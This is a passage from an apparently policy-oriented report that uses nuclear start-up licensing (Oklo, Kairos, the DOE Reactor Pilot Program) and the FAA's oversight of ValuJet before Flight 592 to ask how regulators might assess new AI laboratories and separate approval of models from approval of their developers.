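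Such a decision would be weaker evidence once applicants knew what the regulator was looking for. If half of the unsafe laboratories learned to produce a convincing example, the same evidence would lower the probability only to 45%. The regulator could slow this learning by varying what it asks for and by relying on records that a laboratory creates in its ordinary work, such as logs and messages, which are harder to invent afterwards. It should also not penalise an applicant for having no such decision to show, since a young laboratory may not yet have faced a serious conflict between safety and speed.

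A regulator that counts every incident report against a laboratory will soon receive fewer of them. It could learn more from how the laboratory handled a few ordinary faults, such as a test run on the wrong version of a model. It could check who noticed each fault, how soon they told someone, and whether it happened again.

Even when a developer reports it honestly, its conduct with small models is limited evidence of how it will act with large ones. Staff who readily stop a small experiment, when a day's delay costs almost nothing, may find it much harder to stop a frontier run, when a delay may leave thousands of chips idle while investors wait and competitors catch up.

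## What happens when a nuclear start-up has no experienced parent?

NNB GenCo and Nawah were new companies, but EDF and KEPCO supplied them with staff, designs and working habits. Several American reactor companies have no such parent. Antares Nuclear, for example, started in 2023 and raised more than $140 million from private investors. By June 2026 it had a reactor running at almost no power, as Patel reports in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (2026).

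These companies resemble new AI laboratories more than a subsidiary of EDF does. They have investors' money, an unproven design, few staff and no operating history. According to an estimate in Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* (2025), more than $6 billion of private and public money has gone into reactor development in recent years, and the investors include Silicon Valley figures such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. But a reactor company has less past conduct to show a regulator than an AI laboratory does, because it needs official approval to start even a tiny reactor, while the laboratory can usually train small models without permission.

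### Oklo's first application

Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied in March 2020 to build and run a small reactor called Aurora. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, turned down the application in January 2022 and explained why in a letter to the company, *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022).

The NRC's staff saw large gaps in Oklo's application from the start. Normally they would have waited for the company to fill them before opening a review. Instead they accepted the application and added a preliminary step, which they expected to take five months, to settle four basic questions.

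Two of the four questions were still open at the end: what the worst accident that could credibly happen was, and which equipment had to meet the standards for safety equipment. Oklo maintained that Aurora needed no such equipment to control the chain reaction, remove heat or hold in radioactive material. That could be true of a very small reactor, but Oklo didn't give the staff enough technical detail to check the claim.

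In December 2020 Oklo asked the NRC to pause the review. The following July it submitted two reports on its methods. The NRC staff found them too conceptual for anyone else to repeat the analysis, listed what was missing, and held three public meetings with the company. Oklo sent revised versions in October, but the staff found "no new substantive information" in them.

The NRC's stated reason for denying Oklo's Aurora application was missing information. It made no finding on the safety or merits of the design, did not assess Oklo's management, and left the company free to reapply. But its denial letter does describe some of how Oklo worked. The NRC had approved Oklo's written quality assurance programme, but the two sides never settled how it applied to Aurora. Oklo had also tried out an industry method for choosing which accidents to analyse, then based its application on a different method.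 It changed the design after its early meetings with NRC staff, so some of their advice no longer applied.

According to RadWaste Monitor, Oklo replied that the NRC had never accepted an application of this type for an advanced plant, so everyone had a lot to learn. This is a fair point, since the NRC had written its older rules around water-cooled reactors. An experienced parent could have supplied staff who had answered a regulator's questions before, but they too would have had to defend a new method.

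Oklo could reapply, so the denial delayed it rather than barring it permanently. That makes a mistaken refusal much less harmful, provided the company has enough money to wait. By December 2025 Oklo had not reapplied for Aurora. It told NPR that it had continued its safety analyses throughout and would seek an NRC operating licence once it had built the first Aurora.

### Kairos Power's small reactors

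Kairos Power is developing a reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. It began talking to the NRC in 2018, three years before its first application, and credited those talks with making the review efficient, according to NucNet's *Green light from NRC a major boost for California-based reactor company*. In December 2023, just over two years after the application, the NRC gave it a permit to build a test reactor, Hermes 1.

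Kairos is approaching a commercial plant through a series of smaller facilities, which POWER Magazine describes:

| Facility | Permission needed | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering test unit with no nuclear fuel | No reactor licence | How to build and run the equipment |
| Hermes 1, one reactor producing 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity | A construction permit, then an operating licence | Whether Kairos can build to nuclear standards, then how the fuel, salt and operators perform |
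| Hermes 2, two reactors producing 20 megawatts of electricity between them | The same two permissions | How to produce power and run more than one reactor |

Low power is a scope limit that reduces the harm from a mistake even if the operators are careless, because a reactor's stock of radioactive material and the heat it must shed after shutdown both grow with its power. Just after shutdown, a reactor that has run for a long time still gives off about 6% of its former heat. That is about 2 megawatts for Hermes 1 and about 210 megawatts for a large reactor producing 3,500 megawatts of heat. Failure to remove that much heat from a large reactor can melt the core, as happened at Fukushima.

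Kairos's route has been slower than planned. In 2026 the NRC extended the deadline for completing Hermes 1 from the end of that year to April 2029, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Kairos gave two reasons in its request for more time, one of which was that it had tested new construction methods on non-nuclear structures before using them on the reactor. A reason given in such a request is weaker evidence of caution than records from when the company decided to test the methods first.

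The stages also overlap. The NRC approved construction of Hermes 2 in November 2024, four months after work on Hermes 1 began, and Kairos broke ground on it in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Kairos Power breaks ground on first power-producing reactor in Oak Ridge* (2026). Reusing the first review saved time on the second, but Kairos designed Hermes 2 without any experience of operating Hermes 1. The NRC can still consider that experience before it licenses Hermes 2 to operate, as long as Hermes 1 is running by then. Kairos expects Hermes 2 to start by 2030, which may leave little time between the two.

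### The routes opened since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. One required the NRC to rewrite its licensing rules and set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. Another directed the Department of Energy, which had long approved its own research reactors, to authorise private test reactors as well. The department was to aim to have three of them critical, meaning able to sustain a chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 it chose 11 projects for this Reactor Pilot Program, including three from Oklo.

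The new route has four stages, which the Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025) sets out:

1. The company signs a contract and agrees with the department which safety requirements it will follow. It may propose alternatives to the standard ones.
2. It submits a preliminary safety analysis when the design is about half finished.
3. It submits a final analysis when the reactor is substantially complete, along with its operating procedures and training.
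4. The department checks that the company is ready. A joint group then oversees start-up, beginning with the least hazardous tests. The company proposes the hold points and the department approves them.

The department aims to respond to each safety submission within 45 days. According to Gehin's *Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (2026), a set of industry-day slides, the readiness check takes three weeks, with one week each for documents, the site visit and the report. FANR took nearly five years to issue Barakah's first operating licence, but that reactor could do far more damage.

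By 6 August 2026, five pilot reactors had reached criticality, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). Antares, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics met the July target, and Oklo followed. Oklo did so with Groves, a low-power test reactor meant to support isotope production for medicine and industry, rather than with Aurora. Another company, Deep Fission, had completed only the first stage of approval.

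Antares and Aalo ran what the department called "zero-power" demonstrations. John Wagner, director of the Idaho National Laboratory, said Antares had sustained the reaction with essentially no measurable energy output. Even if all five reactor start-ups went without a serious incident, the formula for clean releases would give an upper bound of 45% on the chance of a serious incident per start-up. A clean start-up at zero power is also weak evidence about the risk of running at full power.

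The NRC's new Part 53 rules took effect on 29 April 2026. They are optional, apply to any type of reactor and let developers complete licensing in stages. The NRC has also proposed letting applicants rely on reactor testing by the energy and defence departments, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

### What they check about the company

Neither route requires an applicant to prove that it has a good safety culture. eCFR's *§ 53.1369 Contents of applications for operating licenses; technical information* requires an application for an operating licence under Part 53 to describe the company's structure, who is responsible for what, staff qualifications, training and quality assurance. The application must also include a staffing plan and a programme for learning from operating experience. Safety culture is not on the list, and the NRC covers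 it in a separate policy statement.

The Department of Energy's reviewers check whether procedures and staff training are adequate and whether the company has put its safety programmes into practice. Companies may propose substitutes for most of the department's orders, but not for two that protect staff who raise concerns or disagree on technical safety questions. It makes sense to be strict here because a start-up's founders may find such disagreement especially unwelcome.

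In other respects the department has relaxed its requirements for organisations. According to Gehin's slides, it removed education and experience requirements from its order on nuclear staff and now relies more on companies' own assurance systems. Brumfiel reports in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) that it also dropped the rule that a named engineer must be responsible for each critical safety system.

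The same slides give the best available evidence of what a start-up lacks without an experienced parent. Christian Natoni, an official in the department's Idaho office, listed these lessons from the pilot:

- Many companies underestimated the work needed beyond the safety analysis, such as fire protection, radiation protection, training and emergency planning.
- Many did not fully understand the requirements they had agreed to.
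- Some sent in seriously deficient safety documents, and Natoni warned that AI was no substitute for expert checking.
- Some skipped an independent internal check before the readiness review, and the department's reviewers then found missing or incomplete safety programmes.

Companies that had worked closely with the Idaho laboratory, or had experience running the department's facilities, produced better documents and got through reviews faster. A start-up may therefore be able to hire or borrow some of what a parent would provide. The evidence is one official's general observations, which don't include how many companies had each problem. But they do show that the department's reviewers caught at least some of the failings before operations began.

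### The case for speed and the objections

Supporters of the faster routes argue that the old system produced very few reactors. Only two reactors approved under the process the NRC created in 1989 have reached commercial operation, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC nuclear reactor licensing rule*. High costs probably explain part of this. Valar's founder, Isaiah Taylor, makes the stronger argument that research has to happen in the real world, so somebody has to turn reactors on. A regulator that wants operating evidence from newcomers must let them operate something, and a very small reactor is a relatively safe choice.

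Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, objects that small reactors can still leak radiation. He says they could put the public at greater risk if companies build them closer to towns without emergency plans for the surrounding area. Nick Touran, a nuclear consultant, points out that the worst possible accident at a small reactor is smaller than at a large one. Both can be right, because total risk also depends on where the reactors are and how many companies build them.

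Critics also worry about the deadline. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, warned in *Making DOE's Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program Work* that the deadline would put extraordinary pressure on the department's reviewers to approve projects. The department replied to such concerns that safety remained paramount. Seven of the 11 projects missed the deadline, so the department evidently did not approve every project automatically, though some may not have been ready to seek approval.

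The department's independence is a harder problem. Congress created the NRC in 1975 partly because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The Department of Energy now does both for the pilot reactors. Each company has a "concierge team" to speed its application, whose members report directly to the energy secretary. The secretary also has the final say on starting a new reactor, unless the department delegates that decision. The current secretary, Chris Wright, sat on Oklo's board until taking office in 2025. Oklo says it won its places through open competition, and there is no evidence that Wright intervened for it, but the arrangement makes it harder to rely on the department to turn down an unsafe reactor.

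The department also rewrote its safety orders without telling the public. Brumfiel found that it had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, and shared the new versions with the companies first. It published them a month after the rewrite was revealed. The department said it had removed administrative burdens and still required reactors to be safe. Kathryn Huff, a former head of its nuclear office, agreed that one deleted principle, keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, deserved reconsideration. But she told NPR (2026) that written rules help drive and enforce a safety culture. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, predicted that shorter rules would leave companies less sure how to comply. Natoni's list of misunderstandings fits that prediction, although inexperienced companies might have misunderstood the longer rules too.

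### From a test reactor to a power station

A small first reactor can partly make up for a missing track record. To start one, a company has to obtain fuel, finish construction, train a crew and pass a readiness review. The company also learns whether the core behaves as its engineers calculated. Oklo expects the procedures, training and organisation it developed for Groves to reduce risk at all its later plants, including its power stations.

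That claim is plausible for skills such as managing suppliers and writing procedures. But a zero-power test does not show whether a company can remove large amounts of heat, repair radioactive equipment or keep crews alert through months of routine operation. The commercial pressure also changes once a reactor has paying customers, because every shutdown then costs money. As the head of the largest American nuclear operator told Trump, "if you can't get the plant on, you can't get the revenue."

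The NRC says it will build on the department's safety analysis where it is sound, rather than repeat it. Allison Macfarlane, another former chairman, wants the NRC to do its own analysis, because a mistake in the department's could spread to dozens or hundreds of reactors. Test results for a design remain useful if the commercial version is similar enough. But the company may have changed much more than the design, with new staff, several sites and customers to supply, so its organisation needs a new assessment even if its reactor does not.

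Physicists can calculate fairly well how a reactor's heat and radioactive material will grow with its power, so a regulator can know in advance how much more dangerous the next stage will be. An AI regulator would have no such calculation for a larger model's dangerous abilities.

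## How did ValuJet grow faster than its regulator could supervise it?

An American airline in the 1990s could multiply in size by buying more of the aircraft it already flew, whereas a reactor company needs permission before it builds a bigger reactor. ValuJet, based in Atlanta, began flying on 26 October 1993 with two DC-9 jets and eight flights a day. It had 10 aircraft in March 1994, 22 in December 1994 and 52 in May 1996, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997). On average, the fleet doubled every six and a half months.

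ValuJet sold very cheap tickets and kept its costs down with old aircraft, low wages and outside maintenance, according to FlightGlobal. It contracted with 21 maintenance firms, three of which did the heavy checks that ValuJet had neither the equipment nor the authority to do itself. The government had reason to welcome new airlines like ValuJet. The Department of Transportation (DOT) estimated that they saved travellers about $4 billion a year, GAO reported.

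Some managers noticed early that rapid growth was straining the airline. A senior vice-president who joined in June 1994 told the NTSB that he found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth". In early 1995 he and the company's president decided to add no more than 18 to 21 aircraft a year. The fleet then grew by 26 in 1995 by the NTSB's count, which would mean ValuJet exceeded its own limit within a year of setting it. However, the airline's plans for 1996, as Lopez reported them in Flight International, imply a smaller rise.

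### The fire on Flight 592

In early 1996 ValuJet agreed to buy three MD-80s and sent them to SabreTech, a repair company in Miami. MD-80s carry chemical oxygen generators, canisters that supply the passengers' masks if the cabin loses pressure. Pulling a pin starts a reaction that can heat the canister's surface to about 500°F (260°C). The DC-9-30s that made up most of ValuJet's fleet had no such generators, and ValuJet had never used its instruction card for removing them.

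SabreTech's mechanics began replacing expired generators in mid-March. The work card required them to put a safety cap over the firing pin of any generator that had not gone off. They fitted no caps but signed that they had. SabreTech later returned the old generators to ValuJet without proper packaging or hazard labels. On 11 May, ValuJet's ground staff loaded them into the forward hold of Flight 592 from Miami to Atlanta, although the airline was not authorized to carry hazardous cargo.

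At least one generator went off, and its oxygen fed the fire. When investigators burned similar boxes in a test, the temperature at the ceiling of the hold passed 3,200°F (1,760°C). The aircraft's hold was class D, a type that was not required to have a smoke detector or an extinguisher. The aircraft crashed into the Everglades about ten minutes after take-off, killing all 110 people aboard.

NTSB named three probable causes:

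1. SabreTech failed to properly prepare, package and identify the unexpended generators before handing them to ValuJet to carry.
2. ValuJet failed to properly oversee its contract maintenance programme, and so to ensure compliance with requirements and practices on maintenance, maintenance training and hazardous materials.
3. The FAA failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression systems in class D holds.

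NTSB also listed contributing failures by the FAA and ValuJet. The FAA had not adequately monitored SabreTech's repair station or ValuJet's heavy maintenance, including ValuJet's oversight of its contractors. It also had not responded adequately to earlier fires involving oxygen generators. ValuJet had not ensured that its own and its contractors' maintenance staff knew about its ban on hazardous cargo and had the right training. NTSB did not list ValuJet's growth as a cause or a contributing factor, though it gave growth a good deal of attention in its analysis.

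### The warnings, in order

The FAA had been collecting evidence about ValuJet for a year and a half. The table combines the NTSB's account with FlightGlobal's list of incidents from early 1996.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 1994 | A regional inspection, prompted by ValuJet's newness and fast growth, produces nine findings on airworthiness | ValuJet answers them all by mid-December |
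| June 1995 | An engine breaks apart on an aircraft at Atlanta | NTSB blames work done in Turkey before ValuJet bought the aircraft |
| October 1995 | A national inspection produces 58 findings, at least eight of them breaches of federal rules | ValuJet answers in December, and all but two findings close on time |
| January and February 1996 | Three runway overruns, a landing-gear collapse and a tail strike | The FAA starts a 120-day special inspection on 22 February |
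| 14 February 1996 | FAA headquarters staff advise considering immediate recertification | The advice does not reach the inspectors in charge |
| 29 February 1996 | Inspectors tell ValuJet that it lacks a structure to handle its growth | ValuJet needs FAA approval to add aircraft or airports |

Recertifying ValuJet would have meant re-examining its fitness to fly. The staff who suggested this in a memo had counted 46 violations since 1993, 20 of them unresolved. They also criticised the FAA for not inspecting ValuJet's programme for checking aircraft structures in 1994 or 1995. Their manager said he had personally delivered the memo to the deputy director of flight standards, who testified that he had not known of it before the crash. A member of staff passed on the main concerns to the Atlanta office responsible for ValuJet, but nobody there saw the memo itself. At a House hearing in June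 1996, Representative Oberstar said that the memo had not reached the head of the FAA either.

In the first week of the special inspection, ValuJet had 132 maintenance delays, compared with about 44 a week in January. The number of repairs it was putting off rose from 12 a day to 58. Staff had probably begun to record faults that they previously let pass, since the aircraft can hardly have become five times worse in a month. If so, the earlier figures were lower partly because staff had recorded fewer of the faults.

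The letter of 29 February stopped ValuJet's growth by changing the airline's FAA operating permissions. Until then, the permissions had only cited ValuJet's own maintenance manual for the list of its aircraft. The inspectors moved that list and the list of airports into the permissions, so that ValuJet could no longer add to either without their approval. They also wrote that ValuJet might have "an organizational culture that is in conflict with" the highest standard of safety.

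Neither side told the public about the restriction. ValuJet announced that it would add about 14 aircraft in 1996 instead of 18 to 24, saying it needed to "smooth out some rough edges". Lopez obtained the letter after the crash through a freedom of information request. Passengers who bought tickets that spring could not have known that inspectors doubted the company's culture.

### Why the inspectors did not act sooner

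FAA staff carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet before the crash, or about three every two days, but they never fully examined SabreTech as part of overseeing the airline. The FAA's maintenance inspector for ValuJet went there in early 1996 and left after a few hours to deal with another problem. None of the regional, national or special inspections covered the heavy-maintenance contractors until after the crash.

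ValuJet outgrew its supervision partly because FAA inspectors followed a national programme that did not include visits to an airline's contractors. GAO found that the programme did not single out new airlines for closer attention either. The FAA inspector for SabreTech, one of ValuJet's contractors, was also responsible for 30 other businesses, 20 of them repair stations. If he found a fault at SabreTech, the FAA's database might not link it to ValuJet, so the airline's inspector could easily miss it.

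The manager of the Atlanta office asked for more inspectors because of ValuJet's growth, but his superiors refused. They relied on a staffing model that ignored rapid growth, and according to the model his office might already have been overstaffed in some areas. By late 1995 ValuJet was training about 40 pilots a month, and the inspector in charge of its flight operations had one assistant, who spent nearly all his time testing those pilots.

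No rule required a new review when an airline grew. The operations inspector testified that ValuJet was doing everything required of it, and that "I had no right to step in and request that they be slowed." Yet in February 1996, after a run of incidents had given him grounds to act, he co-signed a letter that slowed the airline's growth under a regulation already in force. Inspectors had to show that something was going wrong before they could ask whether the company had become too big for its managers.

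It was hard to distinguish ValuJet from other airlines by listing its violations. At the House hearing, committee chairman Bud Shuster said that ValuJet's problems resembled those found at nearly every other airline. He also asked why, if those problems justified grounding ValuJet in June, the FAA had not grounded it six months earlier. At least 13 of the 34 incidents that the FAA cited when it grounded ValuJet had happened before the crash. Inspectors who find faults everywhere need some way to tell which company is losing control of them, and they might have been able to tell from how fast ValuJet was growing.

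The law required the FAA to promote aviation as well as regulate it. FlightGlobal called these duties "largely incompatible", since promotion meant supporting low-cost airlines and their unusual methods. Shuster dismissed the issue as a red herring because the law already put safety first. There is little sign that the duty to promote aviation held back the Atlanta inspectors, who gave ValuJet more attention than they gave their other airlines. It may have influenced the FAA's leaders more. According to FlightGlobal, FAA head David Hinson told senators after the crash that an airline the FAA called safe was safe, and that "there is no grey area". Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996) reported that the FAA grounded ValuJet on 17 June for "serious deficiencies" in its maintenance.

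### Would slower growth have prevented the crash?

Growth contributed directly to the accident, because the generators came from aircraft that ValuJet was adding to its fleet. ValuJet agreed to buy the aircraft on 31 January and 1 February 1996, before the FAA had closed all the findings of its October inspection. If the FAA had frozen ValuJet's growth until it had closed those findings, the generators might never have been in SabreTech's hangar. But ValuJet might have bought the same aircraft a few weeks later.

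The freeze the FAA did impose made no difference. SabreTech started removing the generators about two weeks after the letter of 29 February, which restricted the aircraft ValuJet could fly but didn't affect contractors' work on aircraft on the ground.

The NTSB's stronger criticism is that by the time the FAA intervened, ValuJet had outgrown its ability to coordinate and oversee its maintenance. ValuJet audited SabreTech in February 1996 and sent it a list of faults, but SabreTech had still not replied in writing when Flight 592 crashed. Three representatives monitored the work on three MD-80s for ValuJet. Two of them were contractors, and the agreement did not allow any of them to supervise SabreTech's workers. Three-quarters of the 587 people who worked on the aircraft came to SabreTech from other companies. ValuJet was far from being what British nuclear regulators call an intelligent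 customer, meaning one that understands the work it contracts out and can oversee it.

A slow-growing airline could have hired the same contractor and supervised it just as badly. The danger from the generators also predated ValuJet. The FAA knew of five earlier fires, one of which destroyed a DC-10 on the ground in Chicago in 1986. The NTSB had asked for smoke detectors and extinguishers in class D cargo holds in 1988, and it concluded that Flight 592 would probably not have crashed if the FAA had required them. The NTSB also thought safety caps on the generators would very likely have prevented the accident, and neither measure was related to the airline's size.

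The journalist and pilot Langewiesche (1998), in *The Lessons of ValuJet 592*, looked for the cause of the crash in the complexity of the system. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argues that some accidents are normal in complicated organisations. In these "system accidents", many people make small bad choices that usually do no harm, until a few happen to combine. Langewiesche warned that new rules might add to the risk by making the system more complicated.

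ValuJet's paperwork partly supports his argument. Its operations manual banned hazardous cargo, but in April 1996 its maintenance department updated a different manual to include instructions for shipping hazardous aircraft parts. The dispatcher on duty on the day of the crash believed that ValuJet could carry such parts. Another written rule might have added to this confusion. But a cap on a firing pin and a smoke detector in a hold are simple defences that would probably have worked even if nobody understood the whole system. Complexity helps explain why so many people missed the danger, but it does not show that ordinary precautions could not have prevented the crash.

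If the FAA had reviewed ValuJet each time its fleet doubled, it would have done so at 4 and 8 aircraft in the airline's first five months, at 16 during 1994 and at 32 during 1995, but not when the MD-80s arrived. Reviewers who looked only at ValuJet's own premises would also have missed SabreTech, as the FAA's inspectors did. For this particular accident, a new type of aircraft or a new heavy-maintenance contractor would have been a better trigger for a review. Similarly, a trigger based on an AI developer's computing power would not prompt a review when the developer handed its security to an outside firm.

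### Back in the air with 15 aircraft

In June 1996 ValuJet, which then had 51 aircraft, agreed to stop flying and to pay the FAA $2 million towards the cost of investigating it. When it resumed on 30 September, the FAA let it fly nine aircraft to four cities, rising to 15 aircraft and 18 cities within four weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ValuJet Gets OK to Resume Some Flights*. ValuJet needed approval to grow any further. It also sharply cut the number of its contractors and started with one version of the DC-9 instead of the 11 it had flown before.

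The FAA soon used the cap on ValuJet, which had doubled in size every few months. In December it refused the airline permission to resume flights from Atlanta to Dallas/Fort Worth and two cities in Florida, as CNNfn's *ValuJet expansion halted* (1996) reported.

The Department of Transportation also had to decide whether ValuJet's management was fit to run an airline. The flight attendants' union objected that the same two men were still in charge. In *Order 96-9-36* (1996), the department answered that the earlier problems came largely from rapid growth, that the managers had worked to correct them, and that the cap would restrain future growth. It contrasted them with Frank Lorenzo, whose proposed airline it had rejected in 1994 because safety problems at his previous airlines had gone uncorrected.

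But the managers had chosen how fast the airline grew, so blaming growth did not clear them. DOT also admitted that it had never found an airline unfit solely because of a manager's safety record without the FAA's agreement. An airline needed approval from both agencies, but the FAA made the safety judgement almost alone, and it had just missed the problem.

### Controls on new airlines since the crash

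An FAA task force reviewed the agency's inspections in the summer of 1996 and made 31 recommendations. Eighteen months later the FAA and DOT had completed nine of them, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on Status of the Federal Aviation Administration's 90-Day Safety Review* (1998). Twelve of the rest were behind schedule. FAA managers had also declared four recommendations finished when they were not, and had to reopen them.

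The completed changes included 146 more safety inspectors. Airlines had to list in their operating permissions every contractor that did substantial maintenance, and audit each one on site. The NTSB noted that FAA inspectors had to visit each of these contractors only once. The FAA also confirmed that applicants for certification would have to meet set requirements at each of three gates before going further. These gates are much like hold points, except that they all come before the airline carries any passengers.

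The measures most relevant to ValuJet took longer. The FAA expected to have a policy for managing new airlines' growth by March 1998, and closer surveillance of each airline's first five years by October 1999. That surveillance would have covered the entire period ValuJet operated before the crash.

A new American airline needs a safety certificate from the FAA, separate from the approval of its aircraft, and economic authority from the Department of Transportation (DOT). To grant that authority, DOT must find the airline "fit, willing, and able" (DOT's *How to Become a Certificated Air Carrier* (2012)). Under *14 CFR Part 204*, DOT also examines data on the fitness of airlines that propose a substantial change in their operations, ownership or management. Because people can disagree about whether a change is substantial, DOT sometimes sets a numerical threshold.

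When DOT cleared Breeze Airways to fly in March 2021, it capped the airline at 22 large aircraft but allowed it to apply for more, according to AirlineGeeks' *Breeze Airways Receives Final Federal Authorization, Prepares for Operations* (2021). To exceed the cap, Breeze first had to show that it was fit to run a larger operation, according to ch-aviation's *Utah's Breeze Airways nears full certification*. The cap didn't affect Breeze's immediate plans, because it had 17 leased aircraft and expected three new ones by the end of the year. But it had ordered 60 of the new type and couldn't fly most of them without further approval from DOT.

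ValuJet reached 22 aircraft in December 1994, 17 months before the crash. The same cap would have forced a review then, but ValuJet might well have passed. The FAA had just inspected the airline because it was growing rapidly, and ValuJet had answered all nine airworthiness findings. The inspection did not include visits to its heavy-maintenance contractors.

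## Can the technology and the operator be approved separately?

ValuJet flew DC-9s, a type of jet that the FAA had approved decades before the airline existed, so the FAA had to judge only whether ValuJet could fly and maintain them. Nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States similarly let a designer have a reactor assessed before anyone applies to run it. If AI regulation worked this way and a newcomer used a model that a regulator had already approved, the regulator would have to assess only the newcomer's organisation.

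### Assessing a reactor that nobody has ordered

Britain's process is the Generic Design Assessment (GDA), which began in 2007. The reactor's vendor usually requests it, and ONR and the environmental regulators assess the design for a typical British site. ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) describes three steps:

1. Initiation takes about 12 months. The two sides agree what the assessment will cover, and the vendor identifies where it falls short of British expectations.
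2. The fundamental assessment takes another 12 months and looks for "showstoppers", problems that could rule out the design.
3. The detailed assessment takes about 24 months. Specialists check samples of the evidence, typically on 22 topics.

If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which is valid for ten years. It can also refuse, or issue an interim confirmation that lists problems to solve before construction. The process is voluntary and its result has no legal force, but ONR will not re-examine what it has accepted unless the design or other relevant information changes.

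The assessment can take much longer than four years. The assessment of the American AP1000, one of the first designs, lasted from 2007 to 2017, including a pause of several years. ONR expected the assessment of Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor to take 57 months and finish in December 2026. In September 2026 the government told the regulators to start assessing another American design, the Xe-100. Its developer hopes to save work by reusing documents that the NRC has reviewed, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026).

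The American equivalent is design certification. Under eCFR's *Standard Design Certifications*, anyone may apply without a site or a customer. The NRC issues the certification as a regulation, after public comment, and it lasts 40 years. When an operator later applies to build the design, the NRC must treat the questions it settled during certification as closed. It can change the certification only on listed grounds, such as protecting the public. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the NRC has proposed an overhaul of its licensing rules, so some of this may change.

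Both processes include some checks on the company behind the design. Before each step, ONR considers whether the vendor has enough capable people for it. The NRC must find that the applicant is technically qualified and has carried out its quality assurance programme. But these checks concern the company's ability to design a reactor and defend the design, which doesn't show that it could operate one.

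### What the operator still has to show

A British operator needs a site licence, as NNB GenCo did for Hinkley Point C, and then permission to build. It also inherits unresolved issues, which ONR calls Assessment Findings. These could not be settled earlier because they depend on the site, the operator's choices, its organisation or tests on the finished plant.

In the United States, eCFR's *Combined Licenses* requires the operator to describe its structure, staff qualifications, managerial controls, training, emergency plans and security. The NRC must find the operator technically and financially qualified. The operator must also inspect and test the completed plant to show that it matches its licence, and tell the NRC if new information undermines the results.

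A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 also lets applicants for commercial licences use test data from the government's demonstration reactors, such as those in the pilot programme. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). They must still meet all the NRC's other requirements, including those for their organisation.

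### Passing on what the designer knows

An operator that doesn't know why a part is there may remove it. Britain therefore expects every nuclear licensee to have a "design authority", a group within the company that understands the whole design and can approve or reject changes to it. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) states that this group should be independent of the people running the plant and have a reporting line to the board. This group needs to know the reasons for the design and the research and assumptions behind it, and to be able to reproduce the calculations if necessary. The licensee can pay the original designer to keep the most specialised knowledge, but it remains responsible for the design and should plan for the designer going bankrupt or being taken over.

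The regulators begin checking this transfer during the GDA. When they assessed a boiling water reactor from the Japanese company Hitachi-GE, they reviewed its procedure for recording assumptions and operating limits and handing them to a future operator. The Environment Agency's *Assessing new nuclear power station designs* (2016) found the company's arrangements satisfactory. But in May 2016 it emerged that Hitachi-GE's staff had overlooked a route by which tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, could escape from the turbine system. They had not followed the company's process correctly, and the omission dated from before their training in British requirements. If nobody had noticed, the operator would have received a design containing the mistake. Nobody has built this reactor in Britain, so the handover remains untested.

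For a later design, the regulators left more to the future operator. They required it to develop its own arrangements for managing the designer's commitments and assumptions on environmental protection, according to *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design AR01*.

### Aircraft types and airlines

In aviation, a type certificate covers the design of an aircraft, and the airline needs its own certificate. In the United States, airlines applying for one go through five phases and three gates, and the FAA checks them again when circumstances change (FAA's *Introduction to Certification*). Among other things, the FAA reviews the airline's safety management system and verifies that each aircraft conforms to its type design (FAA's *Completing the Certification Process*). The airline may then fly only where its operating permissions allow.

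European regulators also approve the company that designs the aircraft. Under *Certification of aircraft and related products, parts and appliances* (2013), an applicant for a type certificate must normally hold a design organisation approval, though some small aircraft have an alternative. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires the company to show that it has the right organisation, procedures, skills and resources. Once a company is approved, EASA can accept some of its compliance documents without checking them further (EASA's *Design Organisations Approvals*).

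### What the split saves and what it misses

Suppose reviewing a design costs d and reviewing an operator costs o. If n operators use the same design, reviewing the design once and each operator separately costs d + n × o, while reviewing both for every operator costs n × (d + o). Separate approval therefore saves (n − 1) × d, which is the cost of nine design reviews if there are ten operators and nothing if there is only one.

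Approving the design separately has other benefits even with a single operator. A designer can correct a fault much more cheaply before construction than after it, and investors learn whether the design is acceptable before they pay for a site. Responsibility is also clear, at least in law. DESNZ's *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), from the British energy department, confirms that licensees have primary responsibility for safety.

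But a sound design can be badly run, or have nobody ready to run it. In 2019, the NRC certified the design used at Barakah, when the reactor there was finished but its operator was not yet ready to run it. Weaknesses in the design and the operator can also combine to cause an accident, as on Flight 592, where ValuJet had supervised its contractor poorly and the approved hold had no smoke detector. ONR guards against one version of this problem by refusing to assess some parts of a reactor alone. For example, it won't assess a novel control system without enough information about the plant to reach a balanced judgement.

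Operators also change designs after approval. An American licensee may depart from a certified design without asking the NRC first if the change does not affect the design as the certification describes it. The licensee must keep a record of every departure.

### Why AI strains the split

For AI, approving the technology would mean evaluating the model, including testing it for dangerous capabilities and trying to defeat its safeguards. Approving the operator would mean assessing the developer's security, staff, procedures and willingness to stop.

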